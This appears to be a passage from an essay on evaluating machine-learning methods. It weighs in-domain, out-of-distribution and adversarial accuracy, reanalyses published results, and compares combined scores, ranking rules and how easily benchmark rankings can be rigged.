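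Variation like this is sometimes noise from the choice of test images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 1,000 training runs of the language model BERT-Base differed by a standard deviation of 0.80 points on one test set, but by an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution. Noise can't be the main cause for pixelated images, because ImageNet's 50,000 validation images limit sampling error to about 0.2 points, far below the observed 2.4. On ObjectNet the spread is closer to that limit, but D'Amour and colleagues found it larger than chance would produce if errors fell at random among the models (p = 0.002). With the same test, they found no such excess on ordinary ImageNet images (p = 0.203).

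Language models show the same effect more strongly. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on natural language inference. In-domain accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that test whether a model recognises, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) studies these models further and reports that the more successful ones used sentence structure, while the others largely ignored word order.

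D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. A clinic with that type of camera could not use the standard score to choose among them.

These experiments compare models trained with the same method, whereas the argument concerns different methods. For judging methods, they show that OOD scores are more informative but also require more training runs. If two methods are each trained once, and each has a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds, the seeds alone could produce a gap of up to about 6.7 points on pixelated images. OOD scores from single runs may therefore add mostly noise to a paper's results.

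They also reveal little about attacks. In a mathematical analysis of a simple network, D'Amour and colleagues show that a small shift tailored to one model can triple its error while barely affecting another model with the same in-domain error. But an attacker could find an equally harmful shift for the other model, so the two could have identical adversarial accuracy.

### Why a gain can bring a loss

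When a problem is underspecified, some of the models that tie in-domain do better on the other measures, so a method can improve those measures without losing in-domain accuracy. In other cases the measures conflict. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Ink is useful evidence on data like the training data, so the most accurate model there has to use it. But there is no ink if the network is used before a doctor has examined the patient. A method that stops the network from using ink will then lose accuracy in-domain and probably gain it on these patients.

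Data filtering and debiasing are meant to remove such shortcuts. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, warns that improving one kind of robustness can strengthen or weaken others, so the effect on adversarial inputs is hard to predict from theory.

### Five approaches on three tasks

Gokhale and colleagues measured that effect by comparing standard training on one dataset with four alternatives: adding more datasets, augmenting the data with altered copies, debiasing, and filtering the data.

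For natural language inference, they used the language model RoBERTa and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs derived from image captions. The extra data was MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of American English. Of their ten OOD sets, four came from NLI Diagnostics and cover knowledge, word meaning, logic and sentence structure. Three came from the Stress Tests and cover competence, distraction and noise. The other three came from HANS and defeat shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing the same words.

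They tested robustness by automatically editing the SNLI test sentences in six ways and by running BAE, an attack that searches for word changes that fool the model. For BAE, they reported the average number of queries the attack needed, which is higher for models that are harder to fool.

| Approach | In-domain (%) | OOD, mean of 10 sets (%) | Edited sentences, mean of 6 edits (%) | Queries needed by the attack |
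|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.6 | 61.74 | 79.65 | 53.56 |
| Extra datasets | 87.8 | 63.30 | 80.00 | 54.44 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.14 | 79.97 | 55.06 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.37 | 80.07 | 54.82 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.75 | 64.25 | 51.13 |

Filtering has the highest OOD accuracy, four points above standard training, but the lowest score on everything else. A researcher who looked only at the OOD column would choose filtering and miss that it lost 27 points in-domain and 15 on edited sentences. The other three alternatives gain about 1.5 points OOD and lose between 2 and 8 in-domain. Their gains on edited sentences are under half a point, too small to mean much without repeated runs.

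For question answering, the model had to find the answer within a passage. Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it out of distribution on six other collections, including biomedical questions and school textbooks. The score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference. Their filter discarded the questions that a model could best answer when given only the passage, and kept a tenth of the data.

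For digits, they attacked each model with ten methods at 20 budgets between 0 and 2 and reported the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. Dividing that area by 2 gives the average accuracy in the last column.

| Approach | Questions: in-domain (%) | Questions: OOD (%) | Questions: edited (%) | Digits: in-domain (%) | Digits: OOD (%) | Digits: attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
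| Standard training | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 | 98.40 | 45.96 | 53.7 |
| Extra datasets | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 | 98.54 | 47.36 | 48.3 |
| Augmentation | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 | 99.30 | 53.15 | 59.2 |
| Debiasing | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 | 98.86 | 68.66 | 54.4 |
| Filtering | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 | 95.27 | 33.65 | 37.1 |

On these two tasks filtering is worst on every measure, so any one measure would have been enough to reject it. Filtering's OOD gain in language inference doesn't carry over to these tasks, which is a reason to test on more tasks rather than to report more measures.

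The digit results show a clearer trade-off, unrelated to filtering. Adding a second dataset of handwritten digits raised accuracy slightly in-domain and OOD but lowered average accuracy under attack by more than five points, and it did worse than standard training against nine of the ten attacks. This is an exception to Gokhale and colleagues' summary that more data benefits both OOD accuracy and robustness. Debiasing raised OOD accuracy by almost 23 points and average accuracy under attack slightly, but it did worse than standard training against seven of the ten attacks, so whether it appears to help or hurt robustness depends on how the results are combined across attacks.

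### How far to trust the filtering result

The filter, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and records how often they correctly predict the labels of the examples left out. It then removes the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues had tested it on the same language data two years earlier in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), and comparing the two papers raises doubts about the most striking row in the language table.

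Gokhale and colleagues list ten OOD scores for standard training and ten for filtering. All ten scores for standard training and nine of those for filtering match the averages in Le Bras and colleagues to the last decimal. Separate training runs would almost never agree so exactly. Gokhale and colleagues say they based this setting on the earlier experiments, so they probably reused the figures. If so, the OOD scores for filtering come from a model trained on about a third of the training data, not a tenth.

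The 62.6% also appears in Le Bras and colleagues, where it is a different model's score. They trained that model on about a sixth of the data and tested it on examples that had also passed through the filter. People found the filtered test harder too, scoring 77.8% on it and 88.1% on the original. If Gokhale and colleagues took their in-domain figure from there, the fall from 89.6% to 62.6% compares an ordinary test with a harder one and does not measure how much filtering lowers in-domain accuracy.

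The scores on edited sentences support this suspicion. The filtered model reached 72.3% with one kind of edit. A model that gets 62.6% of the original sentences right is unlikely to do ten points better on edited ones, so the filtered model probably scored well above 62.6% on the ordinary test.

The remaining evidence is the 15-point fall on edited sentences, which has no counterpart in the earlier paper and is presumably Gokhale and colleagues' own measurement. It still shows a drawback that the OOD average doesn't show. But most of the edits follow fixed recipes, and without a reliable score on unaltered sentences, nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from the edits and how much from lower overall accuracy. The attack that searches for harmful changes had a much smaller effect, needing only about 5% fewer queries against the filtered model.

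The average OOD gain also comes entirely from the three HANS sets, whose scores rose by 40.6 points in total. The other seven scores together fell by half a point. On these HANS sets the correct answer is always that one sentence does not follow from the other, so a model could improve just by giving that answer more often. HANS is also where McCoy and colleagues found such large differences between seeds. On one of the three sets, Le Bras and colleagues report a standard deviation of 15.2 points across five runs of the filtered model, almost as large as the 16.8-point gain. The gains on the other two are large relative to their variation, so filtering probably does help on HANS, but there is little sign that it helps with unfamiliar text in general.

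Another difficulty is that filtering changes both which examples the model sees and how many. Le Bras and colleagues separated the two effects by also training on random subsets of the same size. On the easiest HANS set, a model trained on the filtered data scored 94.1% and one trained on a random third of the data scored 56.6%, so the choice of examples made a large difference. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, their strongest model scored 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% on a random 40% and 20.6% on all of it.

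They present the ImageNet-A result as an improvement because 10.4% is higher than 8.5%. Someone who already has the full dataset would see accuracy cut in half. Gokhale and colleagues compare filtering with training on all the data, and the losses they found on digits agree with this earlier image result. When they trained digit classifiers on equal amounts of data, standard training was only slightly better across the range of sizes, so much of the loss in OOD accuracy probably came from having less data.

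### Digits, circles and correlation

Gokhale and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between OOD accuracy and robustness in those digit classifiers, which were trained on 10% to 100% of the data. They also cite a theoretical result that models robust to small changes generalise to distributions close to the training one. These results work against their recommendation, because if a rise in one measure reliably comes with a rise in the other, a researcher would need to measure only one.

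However, the experiment only varies the amount of data within one approach, and more data tends to improve every measure. Someone choosing between approaches needs to know whether the measures agree when the approach changes. In the same digit study, debiasing did better than augmentation on out-of-distribution data but worse under attack, and extra datasets moved out-of-distribution and adversarial performance in opposite directions.

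The robustness scores also have weaknesses. Two of the ten attacks add uniform random noise and do not search for a harmful change. None of the attacks is adaptive. This matters most for augmentation, which trains on changes that raise the loss, because its lead might shrink against an attack designed for it.

Gokhale and colleagues begin their experiments with a toy example, which deserves less weight than anything else in the study. One class of points lies near the centre of a plane and the other on a circle around it. A fifth of the 10,000 points are biased, with extra points of the inner class to the right of the centre and extra points of the outer class to the left. Gokhale and colleagues train a linear classifier, which can only divide the plane with a straight line. When filtering removes the biased clusters, the classifier gets worse both OOD and under attack.

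It could hardly have done otherwise. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the classifier minimises

$$L(w,b) = \mathbb{E}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big)$$

where $w$ sets the direction of the line and $b$ its position. If both classes are symmetric around the centre, rotating $w$ leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is also convex, so its value at the average of all those rotations, $w=0$, is no higher than its value at $w$. The best linear classifier therefore gives every point the same answer and does no better than chance when the classes are equal in size. The biased clusters were the only thing it could learn from.

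Le Bras and colleagues ran a similar experiment with circles and treated the same outcome as a success. In their easiest version, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, but the accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. They concluded that filtering had removed the shortcut and left the real task solvable. The toy example in Gokhale and colleagues includes no classifier that can do the real task, so it can't show whether filtering harms such a classifier.

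### Evidence from newer models

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and the digit network is smaller still. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*, testing 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy on ImageNet, OOD robustness and adversarial robustness. Comparing matched groups of models, they found that adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness but significantly lowered ordinary accuracy. Training on a larger dataset improved almost everything, but for Transformers, a newer family of networks than ResNet, it again improved accuracy and OOD robustness while reducing adversarial robustness.

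Hesse and colleagues divide each robustness score by the model's accuracy on ordinary images, so their OOD robustness can rise even when OOD accuracy does not. A model that gets 80% of ordinary images and 40% of sketches right has an OOD robustness of 0.50. If adversarial training lowered those figures to 70% and 38%, the score would rise to 0.54, although the model would recognise fewer sketches. Dividing the scores does not affect the loss of ordinary accuracy, which is the best-supported example of a trade-off in the studies discussed here.

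*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) tested techniques designed for one kind of robustness on both kinds. The benefits transferred only to a limited extent. The two kinds of robustness were uncorrelated in the smaller of two LLaMA 2 models, negatively correlated in the larger one and positively correlated in Mixtral, a model from another developer. Three models are too few to explain these differences, but the results suggest that a correlation found in one model is a poor reason to skip a measurement on another.

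Some newer studies already report more than their target measure. *Generalist++* tests its adversarially trained image classifiers on corruptions not seen in training. Accuracy on the most severe corruptions is 77.76%, compared with 75.20% for ordinary adversarial training. None of these studies repeats the comparison of filtering with the other four approaches, so the most quoted contrast in Gokhale and colleagues still depends on results from the older models.

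### Why stop at three?

The evidence for trade-offs is strong enough to justify reporting more than a method's target measure, but it doesn't show that three is the right number of measures. In the seed experiment, accuracy on one corruption predicted accuracy on another as poorly as in-domain accuracy did. Pixelation and motion blur should therefore have separate columns for the same reason that OOD and in-domain accuracy do, and so should each threat model.

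A single OOD average can mislead just as a single in-domain score does. In the language inference table, filtering has the highest OOD average by more than two points, but only the ten separate scores show that the whole gain came from HANS. Publishing those scores takes almost no extra work once the tests have been run. Adding an adversarial measure takes more, since someone has to choose a threat model and run the attacks, and it is most useful for methods whose users are likely to face attackers.

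## The case for one combined score

More columns in a results table give a fuller picture, but someone who needs a classifier can usually deploy only one classifier. In the language inference results of Gokhale and colleagues, four of the five training approaches lie on the Pareto front, so dominance rules out only augmentation. Choosing among the other four means deciding, knowingly or not, how much in-domain accuracy to give up for a gain elsewhere. The case for a combined score is that researchers should measure many things and then write that trade-off down as a formula that others can check and apply to every method.

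Spratling (2023) argues in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that when measures conflict, a long list of separate figures makes it hard to tell which model is more robust overall.

### How three scores are built

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, combine five properties. They tested over 500 models on three image tasks from WILDS, including one that identifies species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Each property gets a score from 0 to 1. Write $p_{\text{ID}}$ for in-domain accuracy, $p_i$ for accuracy on the $i$-th of $N$ shifted datasets, and $p_{\text{adv}}$ for accuracy under attack. The first three scores are

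$$s_{\text{ID}} = p_{\text{ID}}, \qquad s_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ID}}}, \qquad s_{\text{adv}} = \frac{p_{\text{adv}}}{p_{\text{ID}}}$$

Here $N$ is 3, with two shifts that arise in practice and one set of mild synthetic corruptions. The attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 3/255.

The fourth property is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, and the score is

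$$s_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.5\,(N+1)}\Big[\text{ECE}_{\text{ID}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{ECE}_i\Big]$$

The 0.5 is the error of a two-class model that is right half the time and always fully confident. The fifth property is OOD detection. Its score, $s_{\text{det}}$, averages four detection algorithms by their AUROC, the chance that an algorithm rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The combined score is a weighted average:

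$$s_{\text{HR}} = w_1 s_{\text{ID}} + w_2 s_{\text{shift}} + w_3 s_{\text{adv}} + w_4 s_{\text{cal}} + w_5 s_{\text{det}}$$

Corso and colleagues think the application should determine the weights, but they use equal weights in all their analyses. They also warn that averaging hides a model's individual strengths and weaknesses. On the wildlife task, fine-tuning a pre-trained model raised the combined score most, but only adversarial training consistently gave high adversarial robustness. A user who faces attackers could therefore choose badly by picking the model with the highest combined score. The score can also rise without any change in a model's predictions, as it did when temperature scaling improved calibration by adjusting a trained model's confidence.

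Spratling instead applies one measure to every kind of test data. The classifier may decline to answer, and does so when its confidence $c(x)$, the highest probability it gives to any class, falls below a threshold $\tau$. Spratling sets $\tau$ so that the classifier accepts 95% of the ordinary test images that it labels correctly. A decision counts as correct if the classifier accepts an image and labels it correctly, or rejects an image that it would have labelled wrongly. For data of type $k$, the detection accuracy rate is

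$$\text{DAR}_k = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,c(x)\ge\tau \iff f(x)=y\,\big]$$

The final score is the mean of this rate over five types of data: ordinary images, corrupted images, attacked images, images of classes absent from training, and unrecognisable images such as noise. The classifier should always reject images of the last two types.

This design also checks whether the classifier correctly labels the images it accepts, which the usual tests of OOD detection do not. Spratling averages by type because anyone can add more datasets of unknown objects, and an average over datasets would then give more weight to rejecting them.

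However, the result differs from accuracy. Under attack, the forest classifier gets 400 photographs right and 600 wrong. If it accepted 360 of the correct ones and rejected 150 of the wrong ones, its detection accuracy rate would be 51%, while its adversarial accuracy is 40%. AutoAttack is also not designed to get past a rejection step, whereas an attacker who knew about the threshold could look for images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. The weights are debatable too, since noise and other unrecognisable images count as much as all the ordinary ones.

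Hesse and colleagues rank their 326 image classifiers by a score named QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). They express each of nine qualities as a number of standard deviations from the average model and take a weighted mean:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score on quality $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation across the 326 models, leaving out the top and bottom 10%. For calibration error and the number of parameters, where lower values are better, the sign flips. Hesse and colleagues rejected a plain mean because the qualities have very different scales. They rejected an average of ranks because ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between models and change whenever someone adds new models.

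The default weights are 1/3 for each of three kinds of robustness, 1/2 for each of two measures of reliance on shortcuts, and 1 for everything else. The weights add up to 6, so adversarial robustness gets about 5.6% of the total weight and the number of parameters gets 16.7%. The top-ranked model, EVA02-B/14, has the lowest adversarial robustness of the top five.

To test the score's stability, Hesse and colleagues recomputed the means and standard deviations five times from random samples of 100 models. The resulting rankings agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend much on which models are sampled, but it doesn't test the weights.

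### A better model with a lower score

Corso and colleagues, like Hesse and colleagues, divide by in-domain accuracy, so a poor model can look robust. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 on unaltered images and 0.40 under attack has a robustness of 0.80. A model with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.63 has a robustness of 0.70, although it gets more images right with and without an attack.

The combined score also counts in-domain accuracy, which helps. In this example the two terms add up to 1.30 for the first model and 1.60 for the second. With a third term for distribution shift, the correction can fail, as these invented figures show:

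| | In-domain | OOD | Attacked | $s_{\text{ID}} + s_{\text{shift}} + s_{\text{adv}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 2.34 |
| Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 2.23 |

Model 2 has higher accuracy on all three kinds of data, and if the models tie on calibration and detection, its combined score is still about 0.02 lower. The reason is that in-domain accuracy $p$ appears once as a term and twice as a divisor. With OOD accuracy $d$ and attacked accuracy $a$ held fixed, the sum is

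$$p + \frac{d+a}{p}$$

This sum falls as $p$ rises whenever $p^2 < d + a$. For the forest classifier, $p^2$ is 0.90 and $d + a$ is 1.10. If its in-domain accuracy dropped from 95% to 90% and nothing else changed, the sum would rise from 2.108 to 2.122. Combining the accuracies themselves avoids this problem. QUBA's low weights on robustness make such reversals less likely.

### Five approaches under three rules

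Even when the scores are plain accuracies, which approach ranks best depends on the rule used to compare them. For language inference, Gokhale and colleagues report each of the five approaches' in-domain accuracy, average accuracy over ten OOD sets and average accuracy over six kinds of edited sentences. The last is only a weak substitute for adversarial accuracy.

Three simple rules for combining the measures into one score are the mean, the minimum and rank points. Under the minimum, each approach's combined score is its lowest score on any measure. Under rank points, an approach gets 4 points for first place on a measure, 3 for second and so on down to 0.

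| Approach | Mean | Minimum | Rank points | Rank points without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.00 | 61.74 | 5 | 4 |
| Extra datasets | 77.03 | 63.30 | 8 | 5 |
| Augmentation | 76.77 | 63.14 | 5 | – |
| Debiasing | 75.08 | 63.37 | 8 | 6 |
| Filtering | 64.20 | 62.60 | 4 | 3 |

The mean ranks extra datasets first, just ahead of standard training, while the minimum ranks debiasing first and standard training last. With rank points, extra datasets and debiasing tie. Removing augmentation from the comparison puts debiasing ahead, although neither leader's results have changed. Extra datasets loses three points because it beat augmentation on all three measures, while debiasing loses only two because it beat augmentation on two.

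The gaps are too small to support any of these winners. The tables have no error bars, and the top two means differ by 0.03 points, far less than the 1.2-point range in in-domain accuracy that McCoy and colleagues found between seeds. Debiasing leads extra datasets by 0.07 points on both OOD data and edited sentences. When augmentation is removed from the comparison, those two leads outweigh debiasing's six-point in-domain deficit under rank points.

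The ranking by minimum score depends on the most doubtful number in the table, filtering's in-domain accuracy of 62.6%, which probably comes from a harder test. If filtering scored at least 63.4% on the ordinary test, it would move from fourth place to first.

### Who sets the weights

A weighted mean sets how much a point on one measure is worth in points on another. Switching from standard training to extra datasets lowers in-domain performance by 1.8 points and raises OOD performance by 1.56. Leaving edited sentences aside, the switch raises the weighted mean only if one OOD point is worth more than 1.15 in-domain points. At equal weights, extra datasets has the higher mean only because it also gains 0.35 points on edited sentences. Ecologists who expect to move their cameras might gladly value OOD points that highly, but those who never move them would not.

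If a ranking has no stated weights, the mix of test data sets them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, so programming counts heavily in the overall ranking, even for readers who don't write code. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases.

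Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose the topics they care about, set a weight for each and see how the ranking changes. They mention an earlier platform, Dynaboard, where users set weights for accuracy, robustness and efficiency. In a study with ten participants, the new interface seemed to help people look beyond the overall ranking. Ten people are too few to show whether users who set their own weights end up with better models.

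Letting users set the weights works for someone choosing a model, but it can't decide the winner of a contest of the kind DARPA introduced, because rival teams can each find weights under which they win.

### What no ranking rule can do

The disagreement between rules reflects a general limit that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for elections in which each voter ranks the candidates. Methods can play the part of candidates and measures the part of voters. With at least three candidates and at least two voters, no rule for turning the voters' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

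- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is a complete and consistent order: if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- If every voter puts X above Y, so does the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.
- No single voter determines the result whatever the others prefer.

An in-domain leaderboard breaks the last condition because it ranks methods by in-domain accuracy alone. Rank points break the fourth condition, as removing augmentation showed. The Pareto front does not give a complete order of the methods.

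Majority voting, which puts X above Y if X is better on most measures, can break the second condition. Suppose the in-domain order is X, Y, Z, the OOD order is Z, X, Y and the adversarial order is Y, Z, X. Then X beats Y on two measures, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so there is no winner. Majority voting does pick a winner among the five language inference approaches, because debiasing beats each of the others on two of the three measures.

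Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. The mean also uses the size of the gaps, and with fixed weights it can meet the other conditions: it gives a complete order, respects dominance, and compares two methods by their own scores alone. But it requires a common unit. In the language inference results, averaging in-domain accuracy, OOD accuracy and the attack's queries per sentence puts extra datasets first, with 68.51 to augmentation's 68.47. Counting the same queries per ten sentences puts augmentation first.

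Accuracies avoid the most obvious form of this problem because they are all percentages of correct answers. But someone still has to judge whether, for the intended use, a percentage point under attack is worth as much as a point in-domain. QUBA removes the units by dividing by the standard deviation across the reference models, so the more those models differ on a quality, the less each point of it counts.

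Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to illustrate a trade-off between a benchmark's diversity and its sensitivity. Diversity is the extent to which tasks rank models differently, and sensitivity is the extent to which irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, alter the overall ranking. If all three measures in the language inference table had ranked the methods in the same order, removing augmentation could not have changed the winner. The best reason to add a measure to the combined score is that it ranks methods differently from the others, but this disagreement also makes the combined ranking less stable.

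### Rigging a ranking

A developer can climb a ranking by training on the benchmark's test data. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on for a given model to rank first. They treat each task as a voter, so training on a task is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up.

For the mean, the calculation is simple. Let $m$ be the number of tasks, $\Delta$ the model's deficit to the leader in mean score, and $G_{(1)} \ge G_{(2)} \ge \dots$ the possible gains on each task, largest first. The developer needs the smallest $k$ for which

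$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\,\Delta$$

A model that is 5 points behind on average across 57 tasks must gain 285 points in total to catch up. If it could gain 30 points per task, improving on ten tasks would be enough.

Gordienko and colleagues applied this analysis to 22 language models on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, and to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. They compared the mean, the median, majority voting and the mean win rate. A model's win rate on a task is the share of models it matches or beats. When there are no ties, averaging win rates over tasks puts the models in the same order as rank points.

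| Rule | Tasks needed on MMLU (of 57) | Tasks needed on BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Majority voting | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These are medians over all the models. A mid-table model might trail the leader by 20 points in average accuracy and gain 50 points on each task it trains on, so it would have to train on 40% of the tasks to catch up. The same model might have a win rate near 50%, while the leader's is near 95%. It can gain at most about 50 points per task and needs to gain 45 on average, so it would have to train on roughly 90% of the tasks.

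Stronger models need to train on fewer tasks to reach the top. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could rank first by training on five subjects or fewer if models were ranked by mean score, compared with one if they were ranked by mean win rate. The calculation assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and does no harm elsewhere, which makes cheating look easier. Finding the smallest set of tasks is hard in principle for the mean win rate, but standard software found it for both benchmarks.

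The rule that best resists rigging is therefore the one whose winner can change when an irrelevant model is removed. HELM, a suite of language model benchmarks, first used the mean win rate but switched to mean scores for a 2025 version, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison.

Much of the protection also comes from having many tasks, and with only three measures, no rule offers much. If someone trained the standard model on the OOD test questions until it had the best OOD average, and nothing else changed, standard training would come first by the mean, the minimum, rank points and majority voting. To come first by the mean, it would need only about 1.2 extra points on one of the ten OOD sets.

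### When the rule changes the order

How much the choice of rule matters varies between benchmarks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied SWE-fficiency, a set of 498 tasks in which AI programs try to make existing software run faster. The score for each task, $r_i$, is the program's speedup divided by that of an expert's solution. The benchmark combines the tasks with a harmonic mean:

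$$\text{score} = \frac{498}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

A task on which the program matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator, and a complete failure adds 1,000. An entry that matched the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and completely failed the other would score 0.33, while one that matched the expert on every task would score 1.0. For the eight entries that Chen and colleagues compared, the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator.

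Chen and colleagues then raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so a failure adds 2 and the largest extra penalty is 1, about the same as the largest reward for beating the expert. Six of the eight entries changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs swapped order. The official leader, Claude Opus 4.5, fell to third, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. They don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor. A user who can't tolerate a single severe slowdown might prefer the original rule, but few readers of the leaderboard would guess how much a handful of tasks can affect the ranking.

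Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, found almost no such effect. They tested 13 language models that look up financial data with software tools, and averaged nine metrics, including choice of tools, efficiency and answer quality. They tried leaving out one metric at a time, giving equal weight to four groups of metrics, and replacing the mean with the median. The top three models stayed the same every time, and each new ranking had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.974 with the original. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so without ties a value of 0.974 means that one pair swapped. Kendall's tau for the SWE-fficiency change is 0.43.

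The difference has at least two causes. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in Cao and colleagues' study, was best on six of the nine metrics, so most reasonable weights would put it first. Their alternative rules were also milder than a 500-fold change in the floor. The language inference approaches are closer to the SWE-fficiency case, because the leaders are nearly level and each does better on something different.

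Cao and colleagues also give an example of a misleading ranking that a combined score can prevent. The smallest Qwen model they tested scored perfectly on efficiency and on avoiding duplicate tool calls, because it hardly used the tools. Either metric alone would have ranked it first, but it came last in the combined ranking.

### Requirements instead of weights

Critics of combined scores can reply that minimum requirements can sometimes identify the best method without one. Suppose a company requires at least 85% in-domain, 63% OOD and 79% on edited sentences. Only extra datasets and augmentation qualify, and extra datasets is better on all three measures, so the company can choose it without assigning weights. Requirements also exclude any method with an unacceptable score on one measure, whereas a mean lets a high score on another measure make up for it.

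The method works less well if the company lowers its in-domain requirement to 80%. Debiasing then qualifies along with extra datasets, and neither dominates the other, so the company needs another rule to choose between them. Requirements can also be as arbitrary as weights. Standard training misses the OOD requirement by 1.26 points, and even a perfect in-domain score would not make up for that.

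Corso and colleagues set no minimum values because the acceptable level depends on the use. Aviation rules can demand a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour, while doctors may accept a much higher rate when the alternative is also risky. This variation is a good reason for a general benchmark to avoid fixed minimums, but it is an equally good reason to avoid fixed weights, including the equal weights that Corso and colleagues use.

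Researchers who publish a method can report the separate scores and the Pareto front, and let readers choose the weights. This assumes less than a combined score does, but small gaps can still decide which methods are on the front. Using extra datasets beats augmentation by only 0.03 points on edited sentences, so without error bars, augmentation's exclusion from the front is uncertain.

Researchers can also report how much the weights would have to change to produce a different winner. On the published figures, a weighted mean ranks debiasing above extra datasets only if in-domain accuracy has less than about 1.2% of the weight. Filtering overtakes extra datasets only if OOD accuracy has at least 87% of the weight, although a corrected in-domain figure for filtering could lower that threshold considerably. Most users are therefore choosing between extra datasets and standard training, and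 the choice depends mainly on how many points of in-domain accuracy they would give up to gain one point on unfamiliar data.

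## The case for tests built around a use

Weighing OOD accuracy against in-domain accuracy assumes that a method has a single OOD accuracy, which some researchers doubt. They think the unfamiliar distribution $Q$ and the set of permitted changes $\Delta$ should come from a particular use, such as reading scans at a named hospital, and that a "general" OOD or adversarial score has no clear meaning.

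### Unlimited shifts

The training data determine the in-domain distribution, but nothing determines $Q$. Taking the worst case over all possible shifts doesn't help, because any model that makes errors scores zero on a test set of its own errors (Bowman and Dahl, 2021, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*). An average over shifts would need a list of shifts and a weight for each.

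The choice matters because success on one shift does not reliably carry over to others. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*. They took CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, altered it to forget some kinds of image, and then trained it further on ImageNet with MIRO, a method meant to preserve what a model already knows. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 62.7% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, but fell from 52.7% to 33.2% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, drawings and other renditions. A paper that used only one of these test sets would report either a large OOD gain or a large OOD loss.

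### When the unfamiliar data were in training

CLIP became known for its OOD performance because it does well on sketches and paintings, where models trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly. But CLIP learns from images across the web, which include many sketches and paintings. An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. This left other sketches and paintings in place, however, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were such renditions.

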